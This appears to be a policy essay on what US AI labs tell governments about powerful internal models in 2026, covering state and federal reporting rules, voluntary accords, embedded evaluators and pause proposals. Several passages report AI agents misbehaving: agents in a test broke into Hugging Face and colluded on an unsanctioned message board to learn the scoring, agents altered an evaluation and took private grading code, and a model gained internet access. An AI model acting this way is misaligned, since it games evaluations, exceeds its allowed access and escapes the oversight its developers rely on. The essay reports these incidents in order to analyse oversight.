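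Anthropic also had an interest in impressing the government. It was suing to overturn the blacklisting, and a tool that agencies badly wanted gave them a reason to take its side. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, one administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that this was working. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 April that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the blacklisting. Judge Lin later cited the briefings and the April meeting when she weighed the government's claim that Anthropic was a threat, according to MINT Research (2026).

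The warnings may also have been good marketing, but some evidence suggests they were more than that. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, said of its claims about hacking that "this is more on the real side" (quoted in Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Telling officials was also risky for Anthropic, because the Pentagon had called the company a security threat and Anthropic was now announcing that it had built something close to a weapon. The export controls in June showed that this risk was real.

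Need and self-interest together would probably have been enough to make Anthropic brief the government, so the case is only weak evidence that a lab would do so on principle alone. Clark may have been sincere, but Anthropic did not have to choose between his principle and its own advantage. It also gave up little by revealing a lead it expected to lose anyway. Clark predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would follow a year to a year and a half later.

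The date of the first briefing would help distinguish Anthropic's motives. If Anthropic contacted officials in the last days of February, before the blacklisting, it can't have been trying to get the blacklisting lifted, though it might still have hoped for a better contract. If it first contacted them after the leak in late March, the model's existence was already public, so the briefing would be weak evidence that Anthropic acted on principle. Notes from the meetings would show whether Anthropic raised its legal troubles, and whether it described the model's research abilities and its misbehaviour in tests as fully as its hacking skills. It would be stronger evidence of principle if a lab that had no dispute with the government and didn't need its help reported a dangerous model even though officials were likely to restrict it.

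## What US labs have agreed, and are obliged, to report

Anthropic briefed federal officials on Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, though no federal law required it to. Since then the labs have accepted several voluntary arrangements, and a few states have passed laws requiring them to report certain things. The details of these rules determine how much a lab's leaders could still keep secret.

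### The early-access order

President Trump signed the early-access order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

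The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* said the cut was probably good, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Ninety days is also longer than the labs' undisclosed models were ahead of public ones, a lead the America First Policy Institute estimated at two months. A lab that cooperated fully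 under the draft might have had to delay its releases by weeks.

The order also bars using this part to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal website Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. But the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models.

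### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials presented it to the companies three days later and said they had no plans to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so what the public knows of it comes from leaks.

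Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rulebook covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. Her source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early versions. Officials will then test something close to what customers get, but they may not see a model until the lab has used it internally for months.

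During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff, though it might equally mean the government employees doing the tests. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment for the first time, but only for a model the lab had chosen to submit and for a month at most.

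It is also not entirely clear which companies take part. Nolan wrote that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The companies may have agreed at the meeting without signing anything. xAI is not on the published lists, but other, unnamed companies also attended.

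Several labs, including xAI, also have separate testing agreements with CAISI, the government's main AI testing body, but these are voluntary too. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, said in May that developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions probably gives officials a better view of a model's raw abilities than testing a launch-ready version would. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and some of the testing can be classified.

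### How free the labs are to refuse

A lab that stays out of the framework faces no penalty. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden, that such a lab might be less likely to win government contracts or be picked as a trusted partner. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

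On the day of the signing, the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advised clients that the government had no veto and that developers still controlled when to release. That was a fair reading of the text, but practice soon differed. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 later that month, it said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. The general release came on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had approved it.

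Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could have early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a regular critic of Trump, and its case relies heavily on the export controls on Anthropic and on OpenAI's compliance two weeks later. But labs have kept cooperating. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A lab that wants to sell a model with strong hacking abilities probably has to show it to the government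 first. The government's main leverage over such a lab is its ability to interfere with the sale, and it lacks that leverage over a lab that doesn't plan to sell its model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House accord. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

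1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

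None of the four commitments involves telling the government anything. Problems are reported no further than the board. The stated aim is to give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That overseer could become the person a lab would naturally call, but the commitments give the overseer no right to information.

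Some of the companies were already doing part of this. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress codified the steps without adding to them, the labs would be legally required to audit themselves but not to inform an official.

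The first commitment applies during training, so it covers even models the lab never releases. This goes further than the early-access order, where access depends on a planned release. A lab that honours the accord would at least have more people who know what its best internal model can do.

### What state law requires

The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

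Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
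- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of these require that someone has already been harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A break-in like that, with no reported deaths or injuries, would most plausibly count under the last heading, and lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much the catastrophic risk had risen.

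SB 53 is unusual because it also covers internal use. The larger developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, so California may have been entitled within months to a summary that covered it, whether or not Anthropic chose to brief the federal government.

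New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must then report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Legislators rewrote the act in early 2026 to mostly follow California's text, so it treats internal use in much the same way.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public in November. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. A lab that concealed something would have more to fear from the political reaction than from the fines.

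SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A lab may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the act. Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff in other roles, and employees in New York, must rely mostly on general whistleblower laws.

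The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state rules like these. An executive order of December 2025 aimed to counter state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the states on frontier AI development, which NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* calls the plan's "deregulatory core". In August several federal bills were pending, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. One would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems, and another would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents reported to it. If Congress overrode the states before passing its own reporting requirement, officials would lose their only legal right to information about internal models.

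### Outsiders inside the labs

In the weeks after the accord, two of its signatories gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

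METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and, unlike bank examiners, don't work for a public regulator that can order changes. Their influence comes from what they publish, but they can still find out a good deal. In a review published on 20 October, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But material withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

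OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

About five weeks earlier, on 9 October, OpenAI had announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals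 had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The later agreement with METR is compatible with both accounts. OpenAI may have objected to how the researchers shared information rather than to METR seeing it, or it may have wanted to decide for itself what METR saw. If the dispute was about disclosures to METR, SB 53's special protection would probably not have helped the researchers, because the recipients listed in the law do not include private evaluators. An employee who took the same concern to a federal agency would have a stronger claim to that protection.

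### A model the lab never plans to release

Suppose that in January 2027 a large lab finishes a model that triples the speed of the lab's AI research. Training it took more than $10^{26}$ operations. The staff use it every day, it behaves well, and the lab intends never to give anyone outside the company access.

| Rule | What would reach an official | When |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access order and August framework | Nothing, unless the lab volunteers it | No deadline, because no release is planned |
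| CAISI testing agreements | Nothing, unless the lab offers the model | Whenever the lab chooses |
| White House accord | Nothing; the auditor and board committee might learn of the model | Never |
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Perhaps a summary, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Within about three months, or on the lab's own schedule |
| RAISE Act, internal use | Perhaps something similar, to New York's new office | Probably on a similar schedule |
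| State incident reports | Nothing while the model behaves | After an incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly; officials could read a published review | Probably months later |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee decides to disclose | Any day |

The early-access order comes closest to applying to the model through its offer to discuss models "under development". An AI that good at research would probably also be good at hacking, so the NSA might well classify it as covered. But the lab would have to start the talks, and officials could not run their classified tests on a model they didn't know about.

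The summaries for California, and any similar ones for New York, are the only regular reports that the lab could not decline to send. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a lab that honestly assessed the risk of escape as low could send a summary that hardly mentioned the most important fact, which is how much faster its research was going.

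California's summary would also go to a state office that usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, and the law allows only staff there who need to know to see it. State officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. The federal government might therefore learn nothing even if California received a full account. If the model tripled the speed of research, the lab would also do what used to be nine months of work in the three months before the summary was due.

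Some labs would not have to send one. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, so it presumably earns far less than the $500 million a year that triggers the duty. Models could also fall below the computing threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needs $9 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would need $10^{26}$ in two years, and would no longer count as a frontier model under the law. If it improves ninefold a year, this would take one year.

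European officials would probably not hear about the model either. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, and its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A regulator could argue that a model which designs the lab's commercial models is essential to those products, but it would first have to know the model existed.

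METR's staff at Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing such a model. At OpenAI, each group's chance of noticing would depend on the scope of its agreement. METR's October review covered the situation in July, so publication might take about as long as it does for California's summary. The lab could also ask for redactions.

An employee could reach a federal official sooner than any of these, possibly on the first day. To be sure of SB 53's protection, the employee would need to work on critical risks and have reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for a model that was only speeding up research. The employee would also have to weigh the dismissal of three colleagues at OpenAI in October, whichever account of it is true.

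## The labs' 2026 calls for limits on self-improving AI

A model that only speeds up AI research would fall outside most of the reporting rules, yet the labs spent much of 2026 warning the public about such models. In September Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. No lab has announced a decisive capability, so these warnings are the closest example so far of what a lab's leaders might say just before reaching one.

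### June: Anthropic would pause if others did

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, published the first warning, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June. It included internal figures on how much of Anthropic's research Claude could now do. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

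Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers.

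The post gave officials a kind of notice that the reporting rules did not guarantee, but Anthropic chose which figures to release. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's later admission about the company's much longer risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that they loosely modeled this on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Leading labs in several countries would have to accept the same limits and show that they were keeping to them. Otherwise, they argued, a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors" catch up (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal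 monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*).

In the post, as quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It did not promise to do so, and in February it had dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

Even labs willing to pause together would have a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The Lawfare article had argued in March that uncertainty about the law was already discouraging labs from cooperating on safety. Even if the government did not order a joint pause, the labs might therefore need its permission for one.

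On 10 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a law under which outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks, including automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to The Decoder, labs would also have to report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days.

Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The export controls on Anthropic's own models came two days later.

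The June essay also has his clearest statement on state control. He worried that AI would soon become too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He conceded that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher rules, but he did not propose any. A system with decisive capability would fall into this category.

### OpenAI's break-in and its two pauses

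In July OpenAI had to decide what to reveal about a loss of control. AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

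OpenAI disclosed the break-in the same month, so federal officials could have known about it by the end of July. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI or Hugging Face told them before OpenAI told the public.

The break-in is a weak test of OpenAI's willingness to inform the government, because Hugging Face could have gone to the authorities whatever OpenAI did. An incident inside OpenAI on 19 July is a better test, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering it. By OpenAI's account, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but as with the break-in, it is unclear when officials heard about it.

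The public learned of other incidents through the press. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), Axios revealed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm.

Disclosure can also create legal risk. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. The state objected to the safeguards, not to OpenAI's openness about them, but lawyers at other labs might still conclude that a frank account of an accident would help anyone suing their lab.

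OpenAI also paused some of its work twice without waiting for rivals. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A spokesperson mentioned a recent training pause in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published on 27 September. If she meant the second pause, it became public within a week of starting.

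### September: slowing down without stopping

More than 1,100 of the labs' employees, including Amodei and several chief scientists, had already asked the US government in July to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he personally called for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if the labs used the time to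 make their models safer.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps and asked governments to require it of other labs. In October, it gave METR the access that step called for. The other two steps depended on rival labs and governments. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

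VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman agreed within hours and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the direction. Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing.

ABC News reported that both chief executives wanted regulation and independent tests before release. OpenAI said it had talked to other labs, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development. It also argued that the labs would need independent auditors if the government would not regulate them.

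On 28 September, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder made a more useful request. In a paper that Olson summarises, they warned that a year's worth of progress might one day take weeks. They wanted the government to see more of how labs were automating their research, and they suggested mandatory incident reports and ways to pause some of the work. With that visibility, officials could learn about a research model that its owner never planned to release.

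### 30 November: three appeals in one day

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke out on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. They also report that Amodei suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. In June he had written only about blocking deployment. A power to block training would clearly cover a model that the lab meant to keep for itself.

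In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and wanted labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

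Neither of OpenAI's principles specifies who would set the limits or judge the safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard measure of progress. Perplexity usually means how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A perplexity limit would be easy to write down, but outsiders could check it only with access to the lab's best internal model.

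Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. The proposal also covers independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. His endorsement fits his long-standing preference for international bodies, but he did not announce anything Google would do alone.

None of the three offered to hand over control. OpenAI has written elsewhere that it doesn't want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". Amodei went furthest. He proposed a law letting the government block training at any frontier lab, which would give it a veto over a lab's most important decision. Anthropic could have offered the government that veto over its own training by contract, without waiting for Congress, but the voluntary steps he announced that day left the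 decisions with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In the largest of those steps, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

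This was a smaller step than a halt to AI development, because Anthropic went on selling and using its existing models. But it still gave competitors time to catch up. Amodei observed that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would use up about half its lead.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone is more than four times as long.

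If a lab needs six months to develop its next model once the current one is in use, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI shortened the work to two weeks, the lab could develop 26 generations of models a year with no wait, 13 with a 14-day wait and three or four with a 90-day wait. (This assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, but in practice staff could continue with older models.) A fixed wait therefore slows a lab most when its AI is improving fastest. It would also give the lab's leaders time to call the government, although Anthropic's rule, as Lotz describes it, restricts only how the company uses the model.

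Outsiders could not have seen the delay, because the next model did not yet exist. They learned about the labs' existing internal models from Axios rather than from the labs' leaders. Six days before the essay, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei confirmed some of this report in his essay.

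### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that the warnings help to sell shares. Investors can take a warning that a product may soon transform the world as a sign of how valuable it might become. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public days before the June post. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that the company wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business.

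The later evidence is mixed. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and a delayed listing would have some downside for OpenAI. Anthropic's November delay was a small version of the option that Marcus thought the company would never take. But Anthropic disclosed the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the offering.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate. He argued that big labs could afford the fixed costs of compliance but the many small developers of custom models could not. Amodei's June plan would largely have avoided this problem, because its testing requirement applied only above a threshold of computing power.

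His November essay also asked for things that a company trying to protect itself would probably have left out. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposing liability protection for labs that merely comply. OpenAI's June agenda, by contrast, would have overridden state laws on the same risks.

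But a slowdown might benefit whichever lab is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised the most direct attack. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the center published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the statement, Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center also cited the dropped pause commitments. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

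The criticism about the pause commitments is fair even after the November delay. Outsiders can hold a company to a standing promise to pause, but Anthropic delayed at its own discretion, by a standard it had set itself, and could have ended the delay the same way.

### Could one lab stop alone?

The labs reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

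OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that a lab can stop part of its work for several weeks and stay near the front. The labs' argument is much stronger for a pause of a year or more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. He disagrees with Amodei about whether to pause first, but his plan also needs governments.

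Only governments can bind a lab's rivals, permit competitors to agree on a pause and negotiate with China. So a lab has a reason to tell officials about an AI that is good at research, even though it can use the AI without outside help. This reason is strongest when the race is close. A lab sure of a decisive lead would have no rival to restrain, and it could take a long pause alone without being overtaken. It would therefore need the state less at the point when the state had most reason to be involved. In practice, though, a lab might never be sure of its lead.

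The administration has so far accepted little of what the labs offered. In September Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Later that month, he had the labs sign an accord to police themselves. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By early December, as VandeHei and Allen noted, the September appeal had produced no new laws.

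A lab that wanted the government to decide whether it should train its next model would therefore have to persuade an administration that had shown little interest in making that decision. Officials might respond differently to a working model than to an essay, as they did with Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview threatened banks and government networks directly, while the danger from a model that speeds up research is harder to demonstrate. The lab might have only weeks to convince officials.

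## The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic separately learned from unreleased models of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government before the public knew, and officials had acted on the information by early December. This is the strongest case so far of labs giving notice voluntarily, because two competitors did it and no known law or leak forced them to.

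Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and city power grids. If only one intelligence service knew of a serious weakness, it might read other countries' messages, including encrypted traffic it had recorded years earlier. A criminal might use the weakness to steal money or forge the digital signatures that computers use to recognise a real bank or software update.

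The software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in the spring were mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could patch. The labs described the new weaknesses as lying "in the underlying mathematics", so even a program without mistakes is exposed, and fixing them means replacing the algorithm wherever it runs. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. According to the labs, the mathematics behind it does not share these weaknesses.

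### A week of warnings

Anthropic had published earlier cryptographic work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On Monday 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but impractical.

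On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency disclosed in its notice that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

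The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint notice that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Late that night eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, backed the call for a faster transition.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's Monday paper. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

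Investors reacted before they had details. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so a practical attack on that cryptography could let a thief spend other people's coins.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement, which the White House promoted, confirming that the government had been referring to their discoveries. Bitcoin rose about 3%, from roughly $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

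### What the labs kept back

The labs disclosed that their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and "exact discovery timelines". They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

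Officials evidently know much more than the public does, since they were able to assess the threat. But it isn't known whether the labs gave them the complete method or only enough to confirm that it worked.

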